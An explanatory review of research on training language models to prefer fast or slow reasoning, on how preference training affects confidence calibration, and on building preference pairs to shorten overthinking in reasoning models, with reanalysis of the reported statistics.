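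The first version of the study tested the models on ten benchmarks with 8,587 questions in all.

- **Arithmetic.** Six sets of word problems: MultiArith, GSM8K, AddSub, AQuA, SingleEq and SVAMP.
- **Symbolic reasoning.** One task asks for the last letters of several words joined together. The other describes a series of coin flips and asks how the coin ends up.
- **Common sense.** CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps.

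In each test, the researchers first instructed the model to reason about the question, then prompted it for a final answer with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is". So even the fast-trained models wrote a chain of thought before answering. These chains were short by the standards of reasoning models, and nearly all fit within 15 sentences.

### Where the extra length appeared

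Fast-trained and slow-trained versions of Llama wrote about the same amount in the first stage, when instructed only to reason. In the second stage, the slow-trained versions wrote significantly more, and the difference was far clearer under DPO (t = 57.14) than under SimPO (t = 9.83).

A t value is an average difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with both the size of the difference and the number of questions. Dividing it by the square root of the number of questions (8,587) removes the second influence and gives an average gap of 0.62 standard deviations for DPO and 0.11 for SimPO. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, but SimPO's is small.

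Because the two answers are matched in length, neither loss gives extra weight to the chosen or rejected answer based on its token count, and the end marker comes at about the same point in both. The additional text must therefore have come mainly from the content or style of the slow answers. Those answers tend to add conditions and considerations, and a model that has learned to do this may continue even when the prompt asks only for a number or a letter.

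The fast-trained models' final answers were shorter, though a single word would do there, and their chain of thought was not noticeably shorter. Ziabari and colleagues present the shorter output as a gain in efficiency, but a developer could get much of the same reduction by stopping the text once the answer has appeared.

### Accuracy by type of task

Ziabari and colleagues report that training models to prefer slow answers raised accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic tasks, while training them to prefer fast answers raised it on common-sense tasks. A later version of the paper adds three common-sense benchmarks: PIQA (physical situations), SIQA (social situations) and Com2Sense (telling plausible statements from implausible ones). It also changes the prompt used to generate the dataset to request answers that show a style of reasoning as well as a conclusion.

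One slow-trained Llama model in the later version gained more on arithmetic and symbolic tasks than it lost on common-sense ones. Its score rose by 7.8 percentage points on AddSub, by 2.7 to 3.0 on AQuA, SingleEq and SVAMP, and by 2.2 and 6.2 on the two symbolic tasks. It fell on all five common-sense benchmarks, by 1.66 points on StrategyQA, 1.48 on CSQA and less than half a point on the other three.

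The mistakes give some idea of the cause. On AddSub, the problems that the slow-trained model solved and the fast-trained one missed tended to have answers with more decimal places (p = 0.005), but the total number of digits made no difference. Fast-trained models sometimes rounded a number or added without checking, which matters most when an answer has to be exact.

On common-sense questions, the slow-trained models often chose an answer that was defensible but not the expected one. Asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, one picked "encourage" instead of "tell story", reasoning that the teacher would encourage quiet behaviour. Asked where to find clothes that aren't pants, it chose "on planet earth" over "dress shop". Other errors were plainly wrong, such as naming singing as an instrument when "fiddle" was an option. The examples come only from questions the fast-trained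 model answered correctly, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common each kind is. They suggest that part of the loss on CSQA comes from missing the most typical answer. Training on fast answers that appeal to what everyone thinks would help a model find that answer.

### How firm the differences are

Some of the reported gains are too small to count as evidence. Slow training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, by 0.88 points, or about 12 questions. The standard error of a single score is about 1.1 points for a model that solves around 80% of the problems. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, but a net gain of 12 questions would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the models' results differed on fewer than 38 questions, about 3% of the set.

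The claim about common sense is weaker for Mistral than for Llama. According to the later version, fast-trained models beat the untrained models on every common-sense benchmark, even when the untrained models were prompted to reason step by step. The table gives its Mistral scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, step-by-step prompt | Fast-trained, DPO | Fast-trained, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
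| CSQA | 66.26 | 66.18 | 67.40 | 67.32 |
| StrategyQA | 65.41 | 65.49 | 65.49 | 65.51 |
| PIQA | 82.53 | 82.21 | 83.22 | 82.84 |
| SIQA | 60.01 | 60.76 | 60.01 | 60.93 |
| Com2Sense | 68.37 | 69.01 | 70.83 | 69.13 |

On SIQA, the model trained with DPO scored the same as the untrained one and below the step-by-step prompt. On StrategyQA, it tied with that prompt. It gained 1.14 points on CSQA, which is 14 questions out of 1,221 and again within sampling error. Its clearest improvement was 2.46 points on Com2Sense.

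Several of the printed differences, mostly for Mistral, do not match the printed scores. In the ten-benchmark version, the scores put Mistral trained with DPO to prefer fast answers slightly below its baseline on CSQA, so whether its score rose or fell depends on the version. The later version lists a gain of 1.31 points on PIQA for SimPO, but the scores in the table differ by only 0.31.

Recomputing the differences does not settle every case, because a baseline can also be wrong. The later version gives untrained Mistral 66.26% on SVAMP, the same figure as on CSQA. SVAMP has 1,000 questions, so scores on it must be multiples of 0.1%. The printed differences for both methods imply a baseline of 67.6%, so 66.26% is probably a copying error. Subtracting it from the score of Mistral trained with DPO to prefer fast answers would give a gain of 1.14 points on arithmetic, but the model appears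 to have lost 0.2 points.

### Side effects under DPO and SimPO

On Llama, DPO did much more damage than SimPO to the skills that the training was not meant to improve. In the ten-benchmark version, slow training lowered the StrategyQA score by 6.68 points with DPO (about 153 of 2,290 questions) and by 0.17 points with SimPO (four questions). Fast training lowered the SingleEq score by 13.48 points with DPO and by 3.32 with SimPO. Sampling error cannot explain either of DPO's losses.

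For fast-trained Mistral, in the later version, DPO lost more than SimPO on GSM8K (3.49 points against 1.28), AQuA and SingleEq, while SimPO lost more on MultiArith, AddSub and SVAMP. No arithmetic loss exceeded 3.5 points. The results therefore do not show that DPO has worse side effects in general.

The settings are an obvious suspect for the gap on Llama, but they explain it poorly. Ziabari and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for DPO on Llama, a tenth of the default that Rafailov and colleagues chose, so the loss tied the model only weakly to the reference model. For SimPO they used $\beta = 2.5$ and a target margin of $\gamma = 1.375$. How far each loss pushes can be estimated from the change in per-token log-probability, $\delta$, upwards in the chosen answer and downwards in the rejected one, that would bring the quantity inside $\sigma$ to 1. With answers of 83 tokens that start out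 equally probable,

$$\text{DPO: } 0.01\times 83\times 2\delta = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \delta\approx 0.60,\qquad \text{SimPO: } 2.5\times 2\delta-1.375=1 \;\Rightarrow\; \delta\approx 0.48$$

On Llama, then, the two losses target changes of similar size. On Mistral, with DPO's $\beta$ at 0.001 and SimPO's $\gamma$ at 0.25, the same calculation gives 6.0 for DPO and 0.25 for SimPO. If these settings determined the side effects, the methods should have differed most on Mistral, but they did not. The amount of training may have mattered more. Each run could last up to five passes through the data but ended early if its validation score stopped improving, so the DPO and SimPO models may have trained for different lengths of time.

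The two versions of the paper also report different results for Llama. In the later version, the slow-trained model lost 1.66 points on StrategyQA, while in the earlier one it lost 6.68 with DPO and 0.17 with SimPO. Whichever method produced the later result, it changed by about 1.5 points or more between versions. Differences of a point or two between DPO and SimPO in this study are therefore hard to interpret, although a 10-point gap such as the one on SingleEq is less likely to be noise.

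### Blending fast and slow answers

Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models between the two extremes by varying the share of pairs in which the slow answer was the chosen one. As this share increased, accuracy rose steadily on arithmetic and symbolic tasks and fell steadily on common sense tasks. A straight line fitted the results closely on the benchmarks they picked to represent each type of task ($r^2 > 0.9$). They conclude that a model's reasoning lies on a continuous spectrum that developers can tune. However, $r^2$ does not measure how steep the line is, and on some benchmarks accuracy may differ by only a few points between the two extremes.

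DPO's loss would lead one to expect a gradual change. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pairs favour the slow answer and that the model learns one general preference for slow answers over fast ones, with an implicit reward gap of $m$. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss has slope $\sigma(m)-p$, so it is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, or $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An even split gives a gap of zero, so training doesn't push the model toward either fast or slow answers. With 75% slow answers the gap is 1.1, and with 25% it is −1.1. Changing the mixture therefore changes the gap gradually, at least if the model treats all the questions alike.

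An intermediate model might reason with moderate care on every question, or it might answer some questions in the fast style and others in the slow one. Either behavior would put its average accuracy between the extremes, but only the first would be a spectrum of reasoning in the sense that Ziabari and colleagues intend. Telling the two apart would require comparing individual responses.

### Related experiments

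Both versions of the study also measure how definitively the models commit to an answer, and the later version adds a rule for choosing between a fast-trained and a slow-trained model's answer. Both starting models are small and predate DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not carry over to models that already write thousands of tokens before answering. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the study.

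Other researchers have built fast and slow thinking into reasoning models in other ways. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* finds a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that governs the switch between slow and fast thinking, and uses it to adjust the model's speed. *Thinker* (2025) puts the distinction into the reinforcement learning task. The model must first answer within a strict token budget, then evaluate that answer, and then refine it in a slow stage. Its fast answers are literally fast because the budget limits their length.

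## Does training for slow answers make a model more cautious, or only make it sound so?

Training a model to prefer slow answers makes it sound more cautious and makes it less certain of the words it writes. Ziabari and colleagues did not test how well confidence predicts correct answers in their fast-trained and slow-trained models. Experiments on other models suggest that preference training often makes confidence less reliable, unless developers choose training pairs that reward accurate confidence.

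"Caution" can mean three things. A model may use hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly". It may give a low probability to the tokens it writes, so that it could easily have written something else. Or it may be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that put "possibly" in front of every answer could still be badly calibrated.

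### Hedging, token probability and early commitment

Ziabari and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each Llama model's reasoning and measured the share of words that appear on a public list of hedges. The slow-trained models gave their tokens lower probabilities on every type of task. They also hedged more on arithmetic and common-sense questions, the only two types for which hedging results were reported. The table converts the published t values into standard deviations, as in the earlier comparison of answer lengths.

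| Task type | Questions | Gap in token log-probability | Gap in hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4,076 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Symbolic | 1,000 | 1.34 | not reported |
| Common sense | 3,511 | 1.80 | 0.36 |

The third measure was how early a response gives a definitive answer. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, judged whether the first 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 sentences of a response answered the question definitively, using 200 questions from each of the ten benchmarks. On common-sense questions, the fast-trained model's responses were more often definitive from the third sentence on (p < 0.001). There was no difference on symbolic tasks. On arithmetic, the slow-trained model's responses were more often definitive at three sentences (p = 0.028) and at nine (p = 0.040), but this is weak evidence because it comes from six overlapping tests. Fast training therefore didn't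 make the model answer earlier on all types of question.

The judge may also have been detecting style, because its instructions were to answer "no" whenever a response explored several perspectives. A response that weighed two options and then firmly picked one could therefore count as indefinite. The six worked examples in its prompt came from the same set of cognitive heuristics as the training questions.

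### Why these measures do not show calibration

Measuring calibration requires comparing a model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right, and none of the three measures uses the answer key. The slow-trained models were more accurate than the fast-trained ones on arithmetic and less accurate on common sense, but they were less certain of their tokens on both, and the amount of extra hedging was about the same. If confidence had followed accuracy, they would have been more confident on arithmetic. Their lower confidence could still be an improvement if the fast-trained models were overconfident, but checking that would require the answer key.

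Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to word it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split between the three phrasings even if the model would name Paris every time. An answer full of conditions can probably be phrased in more ways than a blunt one, which would lower its token probabilities even if the model were no less certain of the answer.

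Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A model that gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 700 right has an ECE of 0.20. If it gave 70% to every answer instead, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help find the 300 mistakes. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence carries no information and 1 means it separates the two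 perfectly.

### What preference training does to confidence

Ordinary language-model training favours calibration. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it can reduce its loss by lowering that probability. DPO's loss does not favour calibration in this way because, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, it fits the probability that one response is preferred to another, not the probability of the response itself.

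In the formula for mixed fast and slow pairs, $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the best gap between the two implicit rewards is finite only if some labels favour each response. Most datasets label each pair once, so for that pair $p=1$ and a wider gap always lowers the loss. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the result preference collapse. The model comes to favour chosen responses more strongly than people do, and on multiple-choice questions it puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

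Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 on such questions for three models trained with DPO. They had picked models with notably poor calibration, so this range is not typical. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers lowered the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 and raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between three versions of Mistral 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that the chat format in which researchers normally test such models is another possible cause.

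*Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) reports a similar loss of self-criticism in mathematical reasoning. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs from GSM8K, each with a correct chain of thought as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. They then had the model check its own answers. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the model flagged only 44.7% of its own errors, down from 67.8%.

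With 350 test questions, these percentages correspond to 59 errors before training, of which the model flagged 40, and 47 afterwards, of which it flagged 21. Unflagged errors therefore rose from 19 to 26, even though the model made fewer errors overall. The accuracy gain of 12 questions could easily be chance. The fall in the flagging rate is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by a simple comparison of proportions), but it is based on about 100 errors.

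A second model, trained on pairs of right and wrong verdicts instead of solutions, flagged only 46.3% of its errors. It rejected just 4.3% of its correct answers, down from 13.4% before training, so it had become more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that DPO can raise accuracy while weakening a model's ability to catch its own mistakes, but because neither set of pairs specifically rewarded a slow style, it doesn't show that training on slow answers has this effect.

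### Training confidence with a simulated listener

Preference pairs can also reward confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this by adding a second model that acts as a listener. The researchers used Mistral 7B to generate ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, also Mistral 7B, then decided whether to accept each response. The researchers instructed it to ignore its own knowledge and blanked out the answer in each response, so it had to judge by how confident the response sounded.

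They ranked the responses to each question in this order:

1. a right answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong answer that it rejected
2. a right answer that it rejected
3. a wrong answer that it accepted

This gave about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO. A hedged response was chosen if its answer was wrong and rejected if its answer was right. In the fast and slow pairs, the slow answer keeps the same label throughout a training run, so the label doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

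After training, the listener's AUROC for Mistral 7B rose from 0.54 to 0.74 and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12. Training on correctness alone gave an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.16, so most of the gain came from the listener. The model also began to abstain, with answers such as "I'm not sure", on 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, although no training example contained an abstention. Before training, the model was markedly less accurate on the questions it later declined, which suggests that the abstentions were not random. The chat version of Llama 3 70B abstained on only 4.6% of questions after the same training.

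The effect extended to people who read the answers. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers to questions they did not know the answers to. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the starting model and 17 of 41 from the trained one, but accepted almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and the informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The tone of the confident answers also changed. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and answered December with 100% confidence.

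Preference pairs can also train confidence without a listener. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) presents a calibrated variant of DPO that lowered ECE on all six datasets tested. The resulting model's chat scores were comparable to those of the DPO-trained model it started from.

### Calibration in reasoning models

LACIE's responses were short replies to trivia questions. The most detailed evidence on long chains of thought comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model was asked to state its confidence in words and as a range of probabilities. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the printed scores for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical on every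 dataset, so one set was probably copied by mistake and the true count may differ.

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its counterpart Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were almost equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129, so accuracy does not explain the difference in calibration. To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning model's chains of thought, then asked the reasoning model for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. One edit removed hedging phrases such as "I think". Another removed alternatives and backtracking, keeping only the steps that supported the final answer.

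| Chain of thought | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Removing the exploration worsened both calibration and this distinction. However, that edit deleted the evidence against the final answer, which would probably make any reader more confident. When the researchers forced the model to reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning, calibration did not consistently improve.

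Other results suggest that reasoning does not always improve calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. It sets the budgets through the prompt, and its light setting allows only two or three sentences, so it may be measuring something different from the long exploration of a reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues also found that ordinary models did not become steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, and sometimes became worse. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling and found that base models became underconfident on GSM8K when they used a chain of thought. The models' most common answer was nearly always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next.

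Developers can also train reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate how likely it is to solve a question before it starts thinking, and how likely its answer is to be correct afterwards. This improved calibration on mathematics and question-answering benchmarks without a substantial loss of performance. A developer could use the first estimate to make a model decline a question before it generates thousands of tokens.

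### Exploration or copied style

Ziabari and colleagues interpret the slow-trained models' uncertainty as a sign of exploration. When the next token is less certain, a model can more easily switch to another line of reasoning, which would help with hard problems. The higher arithmetic scores fit this interpretation, and so does the damage that Yoon and colleagues caused by removing alternatives and backtracking.

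Alternatively, the models may have copied the style of the chosen answers in their training data, whether or not it was useful. Hedging rose about as much on arithmetic, where slow training helped, as on common sense, where it hurt. This favours copying as the explanation for the hedge words, but it is little evidence about the cause of the lower token probabilities.

Both answers could be partly right, because copying the style of slow thinking can change what a model works out next. After writing "however", for example, a model may go on to raise a useful objection. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of slow thinking into the prompts of ordinary models, calibration improved for all three models tested. GLM-4-32B's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

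An experiment to separate the readings would need to vary one feature of the chosen answers at a time. Researchers could take the questions from the fast and slow dataset and write three chosen answers to each, all the same length. One would add hedging words to a direct answer, one would compare alternatives without hedging, and one would both hedge and compare. The rejected answer would always be the direct one. After training a model on each set, they would test its accuracy on hard arithmetic and ask how confident it is in each answer.

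If exploration produces the gains, the model trained on unhedged comparisons should improve at arithmetic, and the model trained on hedges alone should not. If the hedges are only style, the hedge-trained model should use them as often in right answers as in wrong ones. Researchers could run this second check on the existing slow-trained models using only their saved responses and the answer key.

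## How are preference pairs built to shorten the reasoning of models that overthink?

Researchers usually build the pairs from the model's own responses. They sample several solutions to each problem, discard the wrong ones, and mark the shortest remaining solution as chosen and the longest as rejected. Some also cut repeated checks out of the chosen solution before training. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* has the most detailed tests of this method, which shortened one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems by 45% with almost no change in accuracy.

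### How often later rounds are redundant

QwQ-32B-Preview's 13 solution rounds for 2 + 3 are an extreme case. To see how the model behaves more generally, the Tencent group tested it on three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K, and MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems). The group used Llama 3.3 70B to split each response into rounds. Between 76% and 85% of QwQ's responses had two to four rounds, depending on the test set. So did 74% of the responses from an early web version of DeepSeek-R1, which the group tested only on MATH500.

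In more than 92% of responses that contained the correct answer, the model had already reached it in the first round. That round generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV it averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response. The conference poster for *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* gives a lower figure for correct first rounds, "more than 85%". By either figure, the models needed later rounds for only a small share of the problems they solved.

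A later round can still be useful when it only confirms a correct answer, because the model doesn't know the answer is correct when it starts the check. The case for shortening is stronger where the checks repeat one another. The researchers had GPT-4o group the rounds of each response by approach. The 13 rounds for 2 + 3 fell into seven groups, including counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Second rounds often rechecked the first answer by the same method, and third rounds were more likely to try something different. On most of the test sets, fourth rounds took a new approach less than 30% of the time.

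The group also argues that overthinking is worse on easy problems. QwQ averaged 3.75 rounds on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest, although its responses grew longer with difficulty. In its poster, the group supports the argument with rounds per 1,000 tokens, which exaggerates the contrast. QwQ averaged 3.6 rounds in 715 tokens on ASDIV and 3.3 rounds in 2,409 tokens on MATH500, so the rates are 5.0 and 1.4 even though the number of rounds is nearly the same. The rates differ mainly because a single solution to a hard problem takes more tokens.

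### Outcome efficiency and process efficiency

The researchers define outcome efficiency as the share of a response's tokens that the model used to reach its first correct answer. For a test set of $N$ problems, the average is

$$\xi_O=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in the response to problem $i$, and $\hat T_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if at least one round reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the response to 2 + 3, the first round had 39 of the 901 tokens, so the response's outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

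Process efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that are in rounds that take a new approach, correct or not. In the same response, seven rounds took a new approach and contained 323 of its 901 tokens, so the process efficiency is 35.8%.

QwQ's outcome efficiency was about 42% on ASDIV, 50% on GSM8K and 52% on MATH500. These numbers can mislead, because an ordinary model that writes a single round gets an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.4% on MATH500 for both accuracy and outcome efficiency, which made it more "efficient" than QwQ, even though QwQ solved about 93% of the problems. The measure also ignores the length of the first correct round, so a rambling but correct 3,000-token solution with no recheck would score 100%. A response that reaches the correct answer but later abandons it still counts as a success.

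Fan, Qin and colleagues (2025) object in *The Price of a Second Thought* that evaluations of token efficiency neglect problem difficulty. In the Tencent group's own results, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an ordinary mathematics model, matched QwQ's accuracy on ASDIV with less than a third of the tokens. On MATH500 it used less than a quarter of the tokens but scored 86.8%, six percentage points below QwQ. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, but the comparison suggests that long reasoning helps more on MATH500, the harder set.

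### Choosing the shortest and longest of ten samples

For training data, the researchers had QwQ write ten responses to each problem in PRM12K, another set of mathematics problems, at a temperature of 1.0, which lets responses vary. They dropped the responses with wrong answers. The shortest correct response to each problem averaged 1,051 tokens and 2.5 rounds, and the longest averaged 2,259 tokens and 4.1 rounds. So QwQ could already write much shorter correct solutions than it usually did.

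The longest sample worked better as the rejected response than the model's greedy response, which the researchers tried first. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and so resembles normal use. The researchers suspect that the longest sample gives a clearer contrast. Greedy responses averaged 1,435 tokens, only 384 more than the shortest samples, while the longest samples averaged 1,207 more than the shortest.

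Other evidence also suggests that a model's short responses are safe to use as chosen examples. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes research at ByteDance in which QwQ-32B scored two percentage points higher with its shortest answers while using 31% fewer tokens. When a model produced both right and wrong answers, the longer one was wrong in 72% of cases. The researchers conclude that models can tell when they have finished but that common sampling methods don't let them stop. If so, a developer could save some of these tokens without any training.

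The Tencent group compared four ways of training on the sampled responses. Supervised fine-tuning used only the shortest responses, while DPO, SimPO and reasoning preference optimisation (RPO) used the pairs. RPO adds a term to DPO's loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The table gives the results on MATH500.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Rounds | Tokens | Change in tokens |
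|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 3.2 | 2,408 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2 | 3.0 | 2,360 | −2% |
| DPO | 94.0 | 2.7 | 1,930 | −20% |
| RPO | 91.6 | 2.7 | 2,016 | −16% |
| SimPO | 92.4 | 2.5 | 1,872 | −22% |

The accuracy column is of little use for ranking the methods, because the highest and lowest scores are 12 problems apart and a score of 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Supervised fine-tuning clearly shortened responses the least. The chosen responses came from the model itself and were already fairly probable, so imitating them probably changed little, whereas the preference losses also made the long alternatives less probable. The researchers used SimPO for their remaining experiments because it gave the shortest responses, though its lead over DPO was only 58 tokens and comparisons by other researchers conflict.

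### Trimming the chosen response

Even the shortest of ten samples often contains redundant rounds, so the Tencent group tried three ways of shortening it, all of which remove text from the end. In the response to 2 + 3, the first three rounds have 39, 109 and 39 tokens, and the fourth repeats the approach of the third.

- The *first-correct solution* rule keeps everything up to the first correct answer, which leaves 39 tokens in the example. If the model had begun with a wrong attempt, that attempt would stay in the text.
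- *First-correct solution plus reflection* continues to the second round that reaches the correct answer. This leaves 148 tokens.
- *Greedily diverse solutions* keeps adding rounds that take a new approach. If it stops at the first repeated approach, it leaves three rounds and 187 tokens.

The third rule keeps the most text in this example because the second round takes a new approach. More often, the second round only repeats the first and the rule keeps just one of them, so its trimmed responses were shorter on average than those with a reflection.

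For each rule, the researchers used the shortest trimmed result among the ten samples as the chosen response and kept the longest sample as the rejected one. Trimming probably gives a strong training signal about where to stop, because the chosen response now ends where the model would usually go on to recheck. The model assigns the end marker a low probability there, so training has more to change. The results on MATH500, all with SimPO, were as follows.

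| Chosen response | Accuracy (%) | Rounds | Tokens | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.0 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% |
| Shortest sample, untrimmed | 92.4 | 2.5 | 1,872 | 67.6% |
| First-correct solution | 91.0 | 1.4 | 1,016 | 88.7% |
| First-correct solution plus reflection | 92.8 | 1.9 | 1,331 | 80.0% |
| Greedily diverse solutions | 91.8 | 1.7 | 1,286 | 84.3% |

Keeping only the first correct solution cut the tokens by 58%, but the researchers worried that a model trained on such examples would go back to behaving like an ordinary language model. They adopted the version that also included a reflection because it scored 92.8% instead of 91.0%, although it used 315 more tokens per response.

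The 1.8-point gap is nine problems, which would be significant at the 5% level only if the two trained models' results differed on fewer than about 20 problems. The researchers also write that greedily diverse solutions did "significantly" worse than reflection, but that gap is five problems. Even if the two models had disagreed on no other problems, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

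Later work is divided on whether to keep a second solution. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large reasoning model's first solution is its best, which would weaken the case for keeping another. But the developers of Sky-T1-32B-Flash, a model described below, found separately that keeping only the first correct solution reduced accuracy and that keeping one more prevented the loss.

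The introduction to the preprint of *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* gives the reduction in tokens on MATH500 as 48.6%, but a fall from 2,408 tokens to 1,331 is 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches the ASDIV results instead. The abstract of the version published in 2025 gives no percentage.

### Results on easier and harder problems

The researchers used four other test sets to evaluate the version with a reflection. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and AIME24 has the 30 problems from a difficult 2024 American mathematics competition.

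| Test set | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9 | 96.8 | 742 | 382 | 49% |
| GSM8K | 94.8 | 96.0 | 773 | 417 | 46% |
| MATH500 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 2,408 | 1,331 | 45% |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 59.1 | 3,228 | 2,086 | 35% |
| AIME24 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 9,481 | 5,155 | 46% |

The reduction was similar on all the mathematics sets, although AIME24 responses were originally 13 times as long as those on ASDIV. The researchers say their method improved performance on the easier sets, but the results show this only for GSM8K, and accuracy on ASDIV fell by a tenth of a point.

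On AIME24, the score drops by 3.4 points because the model solves 13 problems instead of 14. With only 30 problems, the standard error of the score is about nine points, so this drop is not evidence of harm, but a real loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. Showing that the method preserves reasoning on hard problems would require a much larger set of them, or many attempts at each one.

The results suggest that shortening QwQ's reasoning did not make it revert to ordinary behaviour. The shortened model still scored 20 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME24 and nearly 13 points higher on GPQA. It also wrote more than four times as many tokens on AIME24, so its output length was still that of a reasoning model.

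### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI faced the same problem with its reasoning model. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes several methods, including DPO, for passing the ability of a model with a long chain of thought to one that uses fewer tokens. For DPO, the long-reasoning model writes several responses, and the shortest correct one becomes the chosen response. The rejected responses are longer ones that are either wrong, or correct but at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one.

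The 1.5 threshold excludes pairs of correct responses that are nearly equal in length. If two correct solutions have 1,000 and 1,050 tokens, they may differ only in wording, and a preference between them would teach the model little about brevity. The Tencent rule has no threshold, but it uses the longest of ten samples, which is usually much longer than the shortest.

Preference pairs target length less specifically when the rejected responses can be wrong. Length is the most consistent difference between two correct responses, but if the longer one is wrong, the model could reduce its loss by making short responses more probable, correct ones more probable, or both. Including wrong responses does make use of harder problems, where many long attempts fail. Kimi Team obtained better accuracy for a given number of tokens with reinforcement learning than with DPO.

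### Sky-T1-32B-Flash and the risk of underthinking

In *Think Less, Achieve More*, Griggs, Cao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025) adapted the Tencent recipe. Their starting model, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, wrote more than 1,000 tokens to answer 1 + 1, including over ten transitions such as "But wait". They used it to generate eight responses to each of 12,000 mathematics questions. For each question with at least two correct responses, they paired the shortest correct response with the longest correct one.

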